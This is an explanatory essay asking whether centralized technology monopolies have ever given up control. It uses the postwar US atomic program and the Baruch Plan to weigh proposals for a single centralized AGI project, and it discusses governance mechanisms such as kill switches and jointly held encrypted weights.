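# Have centralized technology monopolies ever given up control? The record, and what it suggests for an AGI project

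## What giving up control means, and what kinds of evidence there are

A technology monopoly is one holder's exclusive control over a technology, whether by law, by secrecy, or because nobody else can build it. Only the United States had the atomic bomb for a few years after 1945, and Intelsat, a US-led consortium, long dominated international satellite communications. Historians and lawyers have studied how such monopolies end. The question now matters for artificial intelligence because some writers on the subject propose to create a monopoly deliberately and say that it need not last.

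Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. A centralized AGI project would be a single national, international or corporate project that is the only one allowed, or the only one able, to develop AGI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives the main reason for wanting one in its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Developers who race each other can't stop without falling behind, but a project with at least a short-term monopoly could slow down during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up AI research itself. The note argues that even a few months' pause at that point could be hugely valuable. The project could also ban some dangerous uses outright, and it could more easily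 guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system and let anyone who copies them run it.

Centralizing AGI development in one project would concentrate power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) judged centralization "probably net bad" for that reason, though with a good deal of uncertainty. It also doubted that the safety gain would be large, because regulation might ease the race between Western firms without merging them, and a single American project might prompt China to speed up. The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* adds that good intentions do not remove the problem of concentrated power, since everyone outside a dominant project would be at its mercy however kindly it behaved.

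These objections are much stronger against a permanent monopoly than against one that lasts three years, so defenders of a monopoly need some reason to think it would end. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says that a project far enough ahead of everyone else might give power back, but that this "would be the project's choice", and that such a project might also ignore whatever checks its founders had written down. Forethought proposes an interim agreement that binds its parties to negotiate a permanent one later. History provides some evidence about whether monopoly holders keep promises like this.

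### Where AGI development stands

As of early December 2026, nobody is known to have such a monopoly. Several private firms build the most capable systems, and their best models are close in capability. In November, Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one composite index of capability and trailed it by three points on another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

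Over the autumn the US government worked more closely with these firms without replacing them. The closest thing it has to a joint program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to bring the Energy Department's laboratories together with industry and universities. Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) reports that a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI has committed over $2.4 billion to it. The partners still compete to build the best model. In October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says this task force will reach out to AI companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that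 it will coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead. The Justice Department set up its own task force in November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general's press release, which said that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators".

On December 3, US officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the accord on internal controls that the companies had signed in September. According to the White House, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by January 31, 2027. These latest terms, like the earlier evidence, suggest that the companies will remain separate.

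Some people have called for a single AGI project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), wants the state to take over the firms. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sketches how the government might centralize development without nationalizing any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials that national defence requires. If the government used it to claim the necessary computing hardware, it could in effect shut down frontier training everywhere except in its own project. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the support of Congress or the courts.

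As December began, the debate in Washington was about restrictions on AI developers, not a centralized AGI project. Amodei's outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build a more advanced successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. Either measure would gain time by restraining all developers rather than by leaving only one, as a monopoly would. A centralized AGI project therefore remains a proposal, and any judgement about how it would end has to rest on the history of other technologies and on argument.

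### Five layers of control

Control over a technology has several parts, and a holder can give up one and keep the rest.

| Layer | What it settles | In the town's only bakery | In Forethought's plan for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Who runs the technology from day to day | The manager who works the ovens | One or more companies under contract |
| Ownership | Who holds title, takes the profit and may sell | The family on the deed | The project owns the models; members hold equity, the US 52% |
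| Access | Who may use it, and on what terms | Who may buy bread, and at what price | Countries "in good standing" buy remote use of the models |
| Know-how | Who could build another | Whoever has the recipe | Founding members each hold part of the encrypted weights |
| Rule-making | Who sets the rules that bind everybody else | The council that licenses bakeries | Votes in proportion to equity, with a two-thirds majority for major decisions |

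The layers of control differ in how easily a holder can recover them. Access is the easiest, since the baker can lock the door tomorrow and a project that sells remote use of a model can switch the service off. Operation is nearly as easy to recover if the operator is an employee or a contractor, since a family that hires a manager can dismiss him. Ownership is harder, because a private seller who regrets the sale must persuade the buyer to sell back. A state may be able to expropriate what it sold, so its sale can be easier to reverse than the same sale by a private owner.

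Know-how can hardly ever be taken back. A baker who has taught a stranger her recipe cannot make him forget it, and the same is true of published weights. But know-how does become outdated. In a 2024 note, Forethought suggests one way to keep a leading developer from getting too far ahead, which is to require it to sell rivals the weights of models that took a tenth of the computing effort of its best model. The leader could not undo a sale, but the buyers would always be somewhat behind and would depend on the requirement staying in force for newer models.

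Whoever keeps the power to make rules can undo a transfer of the other layers of control. For example, a council that sells the municipal bakery but keeps the power to license bakeries can still decide whether the new owner may open. A handover can therefore look complete, with shares sold and new managers in place, even if the most important layer has not been transferred.

### Four questions and five outcomes

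Four questions apply to any case in which a monopoly is supposed to have ended: which layers changed hands, who received them, who (if anyone) forced the transfer, and whether the old holder could take them back alone.

It matters whether a holder gave up control freely or was compelled to, for example by a court. A voluntary handover is some evidence that promises can bind, while a compelled one is evidence of how strong the compelling party was, and it carries over to AGI only if somebody would be strong enough to compel the project. Nearly any handover can be reversed, whether by flipping a switch, repealing a statute or sending troops, so the question is how hard it would be to take control back. Forethought's plan treats this as a physical problem. To guard against the United States seizing the data centres after creating AGI, the plan would give every founding member's leadership access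 to a kill switch, and nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founding members agreed.

Each case falls into one of five outcomes, depending on the answers. In relinquishment, the holder transfers at least one layer of control to parties it does not command, and cannot easily undo the transfer alone. For example, a family sells its bakery to strangers and gives them the recipe. If an AGI project published its model's weights, that would count as relinquishment, at least of know-how.

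In a change of holder, control moves between bodies of the same state or owner, and outsiders gain none, as when a father moves his bakery from one of his companies to another. The change can be a real reform, with new people and rules, and newspapers may well report it as a surrender of power. Forethought mentions giving the model weights to political leaders as one way a project could hand back power. If those leaders belong to the government that runs the project, that is a change of holder, whatever its merits.

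Wider access lets more people use the technology while one party still runs it. One design in Forethought's 2024 note would limit a central project to the first stage of training and to safety testing, and require it to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. That would spread the benefits widely and might do a lot to limit abuse. *AI centralization and the One Ring* considers a similar scheme and finds that it still has a single point of control, because somebody has to keep deciding to license every company on equal terms.

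A forced breakup happens when a court, legislature or regulator with authority over the holder orders it to divide or sell. As with relinquishment, the holder loses control, often permanently, but it does so under compulsion. The line between the two is not sharp. If an owner sells a week before a judge rules, the sale is voluntary only in a thin sense, and classifying it requires judging how much the threat of a ruling influenced the owner.

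A monopoly can end through competition without its holder handing anything over. If a second bakery opens across the street, the first loses its monopoly but keeps its shop and recipe. Many monopolies have ended this way, but they are not evidence that monopolists keep promises to give up control. They are also a poor guide to a centralized AGI project, which would be designed to keep rivals out. Under Forethought's draft treaty, member countries would need the project's approval to train a model above a set threshold of computation (10^27 operations, which the project could adjust). The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to stay decisively ahead.

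### What the evidence can show

Four cases dominate this discussion: the US atomic program, which passed from the Army to a civilian commission; the Baruch Plan, an American offer to put atomic energy under international control; Intelsat; and the satellite navigation system GPS. Case histories like these are good for learning how something happened, including who pushed for it, what the holder hoped to get in return, and which clause turned out to matter. They can also prove that something is possible, but we can't tell from them how often it happens.

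Commentators chose these cases because they resemble what the commentators want to build or fear. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* names the Manhattan Project, the European physics laboratory CERN and Intelsat as the models behind prominent proposals. Forethought prefers Intelsat and borrows heavily from it. Commentators overlook other technologies of great military importance because no single project developed them. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* gives electricity, steel, explosives and computing as examples, and notes that governments remained customers for them, often not the largest. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies in particular are misdirecting AI policy. The record may also omit monopolies that states have kept secret and never given up, since these would leave little for anyone to write about.

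Even four cases chosen at random would settle little. If holders gave up control half the time, four independent cases would still include none that did about one time in sixteen. These four are hardly independent, because the United States was the holder or the leading party in every one and all four began within a few decades of each other.

Counts over many cases can show how often control is given up, which single histories cannot. But the results depend on which cases are included and what counts as an ending. A privatized company that still needs a state licence, for example, could be counted either way. The largest counts also track something slightly different from technology, namely sunset clauses, which end a power or body on a set date unless someone renews it. A legislature that lets a surveillance statute lapse shows that dated limits can work, but the statute gave no one the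 means to overpower the legislature.

Theory is most useful where no historical case is similar enough. The main idea here is the commitment problem, in which a promise fails because the party making it will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop it. Theory can identify the conditions under which a promise would hold, which historians can then look for. It can't show how often promises hold, and its conclusions depend on assumptions about the future. For example, Forethought's worry that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, sustained and concentrated in one place, and Forethought concedes that nobody currently knows whether it would be.

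Finally, draft agreements spell out a promise to give up control, so critics can check the wording for loopholes. They also show what their drafters think a powerful holder might accept. No government has signed the AGI drafts, so they provide no evidence about compliance. Forethought calls its own proposal "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

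## The US atomic program: from the Army to a civilian commission

The US Army built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime program that Major General Leslie Groves directed with British and Canadian help. At midnight on December 31, 1946, when no other country could make the weapon, the Army handed nearly all of the program, including its factories, laboratories and bombs, to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. But the Commission was part of the same government, and the law that created it shut out companies, private scientists and Britain.

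### The fight over the bill

Planning for a peacetime agency began in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. In the summer of 1945 two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted a bill that copied much of the Manhattan Project's structure and gave the military four of the nine seats on a governing commission. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a revised version on October 3, 1945, and President Truman urged Congress to support it.

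The May-Johnson bill called for part-time commissioners and a full-time administrator and deputy. Serving military officers could sit on the commission and fill both full-time jobs, and critics expected the administrator and deputy to dominate the part-time commissioners. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes such provisions as apparent backdoors to continued military influence.

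Scientists who had worked on the bomb, many of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, led the opposition. Leo Szilard and Harold Urey were among the most prominent. The scientists also disliked the bill's secrecy rules, which threatened up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine for a breach. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill. Congress and eventually Truman abandoned it for giving the military too much power, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in The President and the Bomb, an online collection of documents on presidential control of nuclear weapons.

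Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill on December 20, 1945. He presented the choice as one between military and civilian control, which was partly salesmanship, since the May-Johnson bill also provided for a civilian agency. McMahon's bill differed in calling for five full-time commissioners instead of nine part-time ones, and in omitting the exemption that would have let serving military officers take the job.

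Scientists liked McMahon's first version of the bill, which left research fairly free. On February 16, 1946, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, had defected in Canada, and the authorities there arrested 22 people. In a closed session, Groves told McMahon's committee about Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given Soviet agents information on the bomb project. The more conservative members of Congress rewrote the bill's section on information and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

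The armed forces also gained a formal role in the new system. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), quotes Vandenberg as objecting to "a single closed door" to the military or to Congress. His amendment created a Military Liaison Committee of Army and Navy representatives. The final *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the Commission to consult this committee on everything the committee considered military, including the storage of bombs. The committee had no veto, but it could complain to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could take the complaint to the President for a final decision. The Act also required that a military officer head the Commission's Division of Military Application.

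The Senate passed the bill by unanimous voice vote on June 1, 1946. The bill met more resistance in the House, which passed it 265 to 79 on July 20. Truman signed the compromise text on August 1.

### The handover

Truman named five commissioners in late October, with David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, as chairman. The Army did not delay the transfer. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's first report to Congress (1947), Secretary of War Robert Patterson urged the commissioners to take over as early as possible and release his soldiers. He agreed to keep the program running in the meantime. The commissioners toured the main sites for two weeks in November and spent December arranging contracts, staff and bank accounts.

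*Executive Order 9816* (Truman, 1946) then transferred to the Commission all fissionable material, all atomic weapons and their parts, the plants, the patents, the contracts and the technical information. The Secretary of War could keep particular items only if the Commission agreed to his request or Truman overruled it. Civilian employees moved to the Commission, and officers stayed on loan.

The Atomic Energy Commission took over an organisation with more than 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian, and more than 50,000 people working for its contractors. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium, covered 59,000 acres. Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, covered nearly 400,000, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had 45,000. The Commission also received $501 million from the War Department, a little over half of it already committed.

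Daily work hardly changed. The Commission told transferred staff to carry on as before, General Electric went on running Hanford, and the University of California kept its contract for Los Alamos. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer, became the Commission's acting deputy general manager, and Groves agreed to act as a consultant. The commissioners kept the Army's security measures in full force while reviewing them.

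### What the 1946 Act did to everyone else

The Army had run the project largely on the President's wartime powers, which Congress might have let lapse in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly with no end date.

The Commission took ownership of all fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and compensated private owners. Nobody else could own a plant able to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Miners could still dig up uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or move more than trivial amounts. Congress barred new patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, and it revoked existing ones with compensation. Companies could apply for licences to use atomic energy in industry, but only after the Commission had reported on each kind of use and Congress had had ninety days in session to consider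 the report. Congress also told the Commission to refuse any licence that might help a private firm build a monopoly.

The secrecy rule went further than ordinary classification because it covered information by subject, no matter who produced it. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, except for whatever the Commission chose to release. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from published papers would hold restricted data as soon as she wrote it down. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule is still in force. Anyone who passed on restricted data in order to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment, whereas the bill the scientists had campaigned against carried penalties of ten years in prison.

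Congress left two ways for the monopoly to loosen. Any later treaty, or any international agreement that Congress approved, would override any conflicting part of the Act. The Act also banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy only until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed. The second provision is close to an exit condition, a stated event or test that obliges a holder to hand over control. It was weak because Congress alone would judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and no foreign government could invoke it. That same summer, the United States offered international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, but the offer failed. Congress later relaxed the ban by amending the law and never made the declaration.

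### Britain's exclusion

Britain had better grounds than anyone for expecting a share. Its scientists had worked on the bomb, and it held two written promises. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the weapon against others, or pass on information about it, without the other's consent. They signed a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944 that called for full collaboration for military and commercial purposes to continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it.

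Neither the Quebec Agreement nor the Hyde Park memorandum survived the 1946 Act. Congress made no exception to the secrecy rule for wartime partners, and it barred the Commission from supplying fissionable material to any foreign government. The Senate had never seen the Quebec Agreement. American officials were puzzled when the British mentioned the Hyde Park memorandum, because the American copy had been lost among Roosevelt's papers. Senator McMahon, the Act's sponsor, told Churchill in 1952 that it would not have passed if senators had known of the agreement. He may have been right, but he was speaking six years later to the leader of a country the Act had hurt, and the Gouzenko spy case had made Congress unwilling to share atomic secrets.

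Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Cooperation with the United States resumed gradually. In January 1948 Britain gave up its Quebec veto over American use of the bomb and received a limited exchange of information. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Commission to give other nations certain restricted data, subject to a presidential determination and notice to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Full sharing began only in 1958. That January Lewis Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, proposed letting the President share nuclear information with allies that made "substantial and material contributions" to defence. Congress amended the law in June, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement in July.

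Strauss's test was what an ally could contribute, and by 1958 Britain had its own nuclear weapons and had hosted American bombers for ten years. Before then, written American promises had not been enough to secure cooperation for Britain. They bound only the president who made them, carried no penalty if broken, and were unknown to Congress, which could override them.

### How the bombs went back to the military

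The armed forces began asking for the return of the weapons in December 1946, the month of the handover, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). In November 1947 the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee wrote to Lilienthal that the services needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them. Officers argued that a commander must control his own equipment, and that crews could not rely on a bomb they had never handled. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain and needed constant inspection by the people who designed them.

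In July 1948, with the Soviet Union blockading Berlin, James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused, citing public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the general world situation. According to Forrestal, he also said he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

Civilian custody already depended heavily on military staff. At one storage site in this period, code-named Baker, the Commission had eleven employees and the military had about 500, who inspected, maintained and guarded the weapons under the Commission's supervision. Section 6 of the 1946 Act also let the President direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it, so he could transfer the stockpile without asking Congress.

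Truman began to do so in 1950. After the Korean War broke out, he let the military store the non-nuclear parts of bombs in Britain, on Guam and on aircraft carriers, so that in a crisis only the nuclear cores would have to be flown out. In April 1951 he approved giving the military a small number of complete weapons, which reached Guam in June. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, learned of the request indirectly and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided. At least one of Dean's colleagues thought that the Commission's custody had become "an empty concept".

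Under a policy that Truman approved in September 1952, the Defense Department would hold all weapons stored abroad and as many at home as military readiness required. In 1953 Eisenhower let the military hold nuclear cores to match the non-nuclear parts already deployed at locations under sole US control. In 1956, after a practice alert had exposed serious delays, he approved the automatic transfer of every finished weapon if commanders declared an emergency. The Commission kept formal custody of the most powerful deployed bombs, those above 600 kilotons, but from 1957 military officers acted as its custodians. In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the Defense Department custody of these bombs too, leaving the Commission only a central reserve. In March 1967 the two agencies signed an agreement that transferred the remaining finished weapons to the Defense Department.

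The stockpile had grown from 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959. Government censors blacked out the number each agency held. The custody history attributes the final step to the need for a faster response. Missiles stood ready in silos and submarines, decisions that once took hours now took minutes, and a civilian custodian beside each warhead would have caused delay. By then the Commission no longer objected.

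The President kept the decision to use the weapons throughout. *The President and the Bomb* stresses that custody of the bombs did not entitle the military to use one without the President's authorization, given directly or by delegation.

The United States gave allied forces still less control over its weapons. From 1957 it offered warheads for the defence of NATO, its alliance with Canada and Western European countries, but American custodians were to control them until release. The rule was that no one should be able to get at a weapon without permission except by force. Some members of Congress doubted that this rule held in practice. Representative Chet Holifield argued in 1960 that the United States lost custody once an allied interceptor took off with an American weapon. Senator Clinton Anderson thought it lost custody as soon as crews attached the weapon to the aircraft. The administration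 insisted that custody remained American throughout, and Anderson proposed legislation that would have openly recognized joint possession.

### Reactors, fuel and enrichment

Civilian atomic energy passed slowly to people outside the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (*Public Law 703*) allowed companies to build and own reactors under federal licences. The Eisenhower administration wanted a private nuclear industry, partly to justify what the government had spent on weapons. Companies hesitated because several research reactors had suffered accidents, and in 1957 Congress had to cap private liability before they would invest in earnest.

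The government owned the fuel in these private reactors for another decade. In August 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium under licence, but the government kept the enrichment plants.

By then the Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics said it could not do both jobs honestly. Congress abolished it, effective January 1975. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons laboratories, bomb factories and enrichment plants went to an energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Both successors were federal bodies, so control had again moved from one part of the government to another, though the regulator no longer ran the plants.

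The government came closest to giving up the old monopoly when it sold its uranium enrichment business. In 1992 Congress moved enrichment into a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation, and in July 1998 the government sold all its shares in the company to the public for about $1.9 billion, including cash the company borrowed and paid to the Treasury. The Energy Department kept the two big plants and leased them to the company.

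Foreign enrichers had taken much of the market by then, often with centrifuges that needed far less electricity than the American plants. The company stopped enriching at its last plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, in 2013, filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy. After Paducah stopped enriching, the only commercial enrichment plant working in the United States belonged to Urenco, a European company one-third owned by the British government.

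### How far control moved

| Layer | Under the Army | After the 1947 handover | What outsiders gained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Officers directing contractors | Civilian officials directing largely the same contractors | Companies running their own reactors from the late 1950s |
| Ownership | War Department | The Commission, which also took title to all fissionable material | Reactors after 1954, fuel after 1964, the enrichment company in 1998 |
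| Access | The wartime military | The Commission, with weapons going to the forces on the President's order | Allied forces, under American custodians |
| Know-how | Wartime secrecy, partly shared with Britain | Restricted data, closed to all foreigners | Declassified reactor science; weapons information for Britain from 1958 |
| Rule-making | The President, on war powers | Congress, the President and the Commission | Nothing |

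By this test, the 1947 handover only changed who held control within the US government. The later transfers of reactors, fuel and the enrichment company do count as relinquishment, because private owners acquired property that the government could not simply reclaim. These transfers came eight, eighteen and fifty-two years after the Act, and none included weapons. Competition ended the American monopoly on the bomb when the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

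There is still a good case that moving control from the Army to a civilian commission mattered. The military pressed Lilienthal for two years to give up the weapons, but he refused, and Truman sided with the civilians in the middle of the Berlin crisis. The Army's rivals inside the government could now see what the Army was doing and argue with it, and a joint committee of Congress had a legal right to be kept informed. Civilian agencies have designed and built American nuclear weapons ever since. The reform also shows that insiders can force a change. The government needed physicists to keep working on atomic energy, and one argument for civilian control was that it would help secure their cooperation.

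However, the reform's main safeguard depended on who was president. Under the same law, Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands in 1948 and began returning them to the military in 1950. The parts of the Act that excluded outsiders lasted much longer. The government owned all nuclear fuel for eighteen years, and it still decides who may publish what about bomb design.

The two readings are compatible because civilian officials gained power over soldiers while the state gained power over everyone else. The Army gave up the project because Congress and the President had authority over it and could have forced the transfer if Patterson had resisted. Nobody had comparable authority over the United States when Britain asked it to honour the Hyde Park memorandum. If a defence ministry passed an AGI project to a civilian agency, the ministry would be in the Army's position and other countries would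 be in Britain's.

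## The Baruch Plan: an offer to give up the bomb that failed

In the summer of 1946, while Congress was closing American atomic energy to foreigners, the United States offered to place it under an international body. Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as his delegate, presented the offer on June 14 to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. This commission of twelve countries, unrelated to the American agency of the same name, was responsible for finding ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses.

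On paper, the offer covered all five layers of control. An international authority would run the dangerous plants, own what they produced, license other users, hold the know-how and make the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, and the two governments spent the rest of the year arguing mostly about who should move first.

### An authority to own the uranium

The plan began with a committee that Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed in January 1946 under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the work to a small group of consultants, including David Lilienthal, who would soon chair the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, and Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war. Oppenheimer wrote most of the group's report.

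*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) called it unrealistic to rely on a treaty that simply outlawed atomic weapons, and it also rejected a ban backed only by international inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so if countries may lawfully own such plants, an inspector who finds one has to guess what the owner intends. If only an international authority may run them, finding one in anyone else's hands proves a violation.

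They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made material usable in bombs. It would also do weapons research, because its staff could not recognise a secret bomb program without knowing how bombs worked. Countries could still run power reactors and laboratories under licence.

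The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If the arrangement collapsed, each power could seize the plants on its own soil, and none would start far ahead of the others. The consultants expected a seizure to be an unmistakable warning that would give other countries time to respond, though they did not claim that the arrangement would make atomic war impossible. Baruch later estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

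Part of the scheme depended on the consultants' hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured", or made useless in a bomb, by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element. Other scientists and General Groves criticised the idea almost at once, and it has never worked as the consultants hoped. Controlling uranium also looked easier in 1946 than it did a few years later, after prospectors had found that the ore was fairly common.

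The consultants expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, with or without an agreement. They argued that international control would only speed up the loss of an advantage the United States could not keep.

### What Baruch changed

Truman picked Baruch in March 1946 mainly because Congress and conservatives trusted him, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He kept the Authority they had proposed but gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining, and he added punishments for violations.

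In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Zaidi and Dafoe take this to include the possibility of atomic attack. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted to remove this veto in cases where a country broke its promises about atomic energy.

Baruch's critics thought the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country violated the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. But Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he had little room to give way. The Soviet government valued the veto because it expected the other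 Security Council members to side with the United States.

Baruch listed five offences that would bring punishment:

- illegal possession or use of a bomb
- illegal possession or separation of material fit for one
- seizure of the Authority's property
- wilful interference with the Authority's work
- dangerous projects without a licence

These are mostly things a country might do to get a bomb. The list doesn't include putting off giving up bombs a country already had, and American possession would remain legal until the treaty's terms prohibited it.

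### Who moves first

Baruch made American disarmament depend on an "adequate system for control". Once governments had agreed on the system, put it "into effective operation" and set up punishments, countries would stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones as the treaty required, and the Authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. Baruch gave no date and left the stages to a charter that nobody had written. He added that the American contribution was subject to "our constitutional processes", so Congress would have a say.

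American officials had been arguing for months about the order of steps. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime science office, proposed first sharing basic science, then starting inspections, and finally having the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses. A State Department version in December allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one had finished. When Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow that month, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to put them back.

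The consultants insisted only that the Authority begin by getting control of raw materials because, they wrote, nothing else would work without it. Governments could negotiate the rest of the schedule, which would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether it worked. The consultants also reassured American readers that, because the plants and bombs would stay in the United States during the transition, a breakdown would leave the country "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons."

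The United States would give up little in the early stages, so it could abandon the process partway through without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". They attribute the problem to Baruch, who wanted an early survey of uranium, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had already put raw materials first in March. The survey would have covered every country, but the Soviet Union would have given up the most. Wallace observed that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States, he wrote, was "asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately" and would then decide whether to go on playing.

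Washington also had a reason for wanting controls before disarmament. It was rapidly bringing its troops home from Europe while Soviet armies remained there, and it would not give up the atomic deterrent without adequate controls, according to the Energy Department's history in OSTI's *International Control*.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on June 19 with a draft treaty that reversed the Baruch Plan's order by putting disarmament before controls. According to a cable the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) sent home that evening, signatories would promise not to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. One UN committee would arrange exchanges of scientific information, and another would study ways of preventing harmful uses, including a system of sanctions. Each country would have six months to pass laws for punishing its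 own violators, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). Gromyko said in July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but the Soviet Union would keep its veto there.

| Time | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | Countries create the Authority. The United States keeps its bombs and may go on making them. | Countries ban atomic weapons. The United States has three months to destroy its bombs. |
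| Early | The Authority surveys uranium everywhere, including inside the Soviet Union. | Each country passes its own laws against violations. |
| Later, with no date | The Authority takes over plants and receives more American know-how. | UN committees work out how to share information and check compliance. |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of them. | International controls begin, if the Security Council agrees on any. |
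| Exposed in the meantime | The Soviet Union, which has opened its territory while only its rival has bombs. | The United States, which has no bombs and can't tell whether its rival is building any. |

If an agreement that followed the American order had collapsed after two years, the United States would have had more bombs than at the start and a good map of Soviet uranium, while the Soviet Union would have gained mostly theoretical knowledge. Under the Soviet order, a collapse at the same point would have left the United States with no bombs. It could probably have made new ones fairly quickly, but only if it noticed the need in time, since the draft did not oblige it to demolish its factories.

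In principle, the two sides could have traded steps of equal value, such as some bombs for some inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that this was hard because the two governments disagreed about each side's strength and the value of each step, so a trade that looked equal in Washington might look lopsided in Moscow. Inspection was also difficult because inspectors with enough access to satisfy the Americans that no secret program existed would have learned a great deal about Soviet military weaknesses, and Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory.

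### What happened during the talks

The United States went on making bombs during the negotiations. The consultants had said its plants need not stop, and Baruch offered no freeze. In July 1946, about two weeks after Gromyko's reply, the Army and Navy began testing atomic bombs against a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They exploded two that month. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the tests to rivalry between the armed services. They may well be right about the motive, but the timing can't have helped Baruch persuade anyone.

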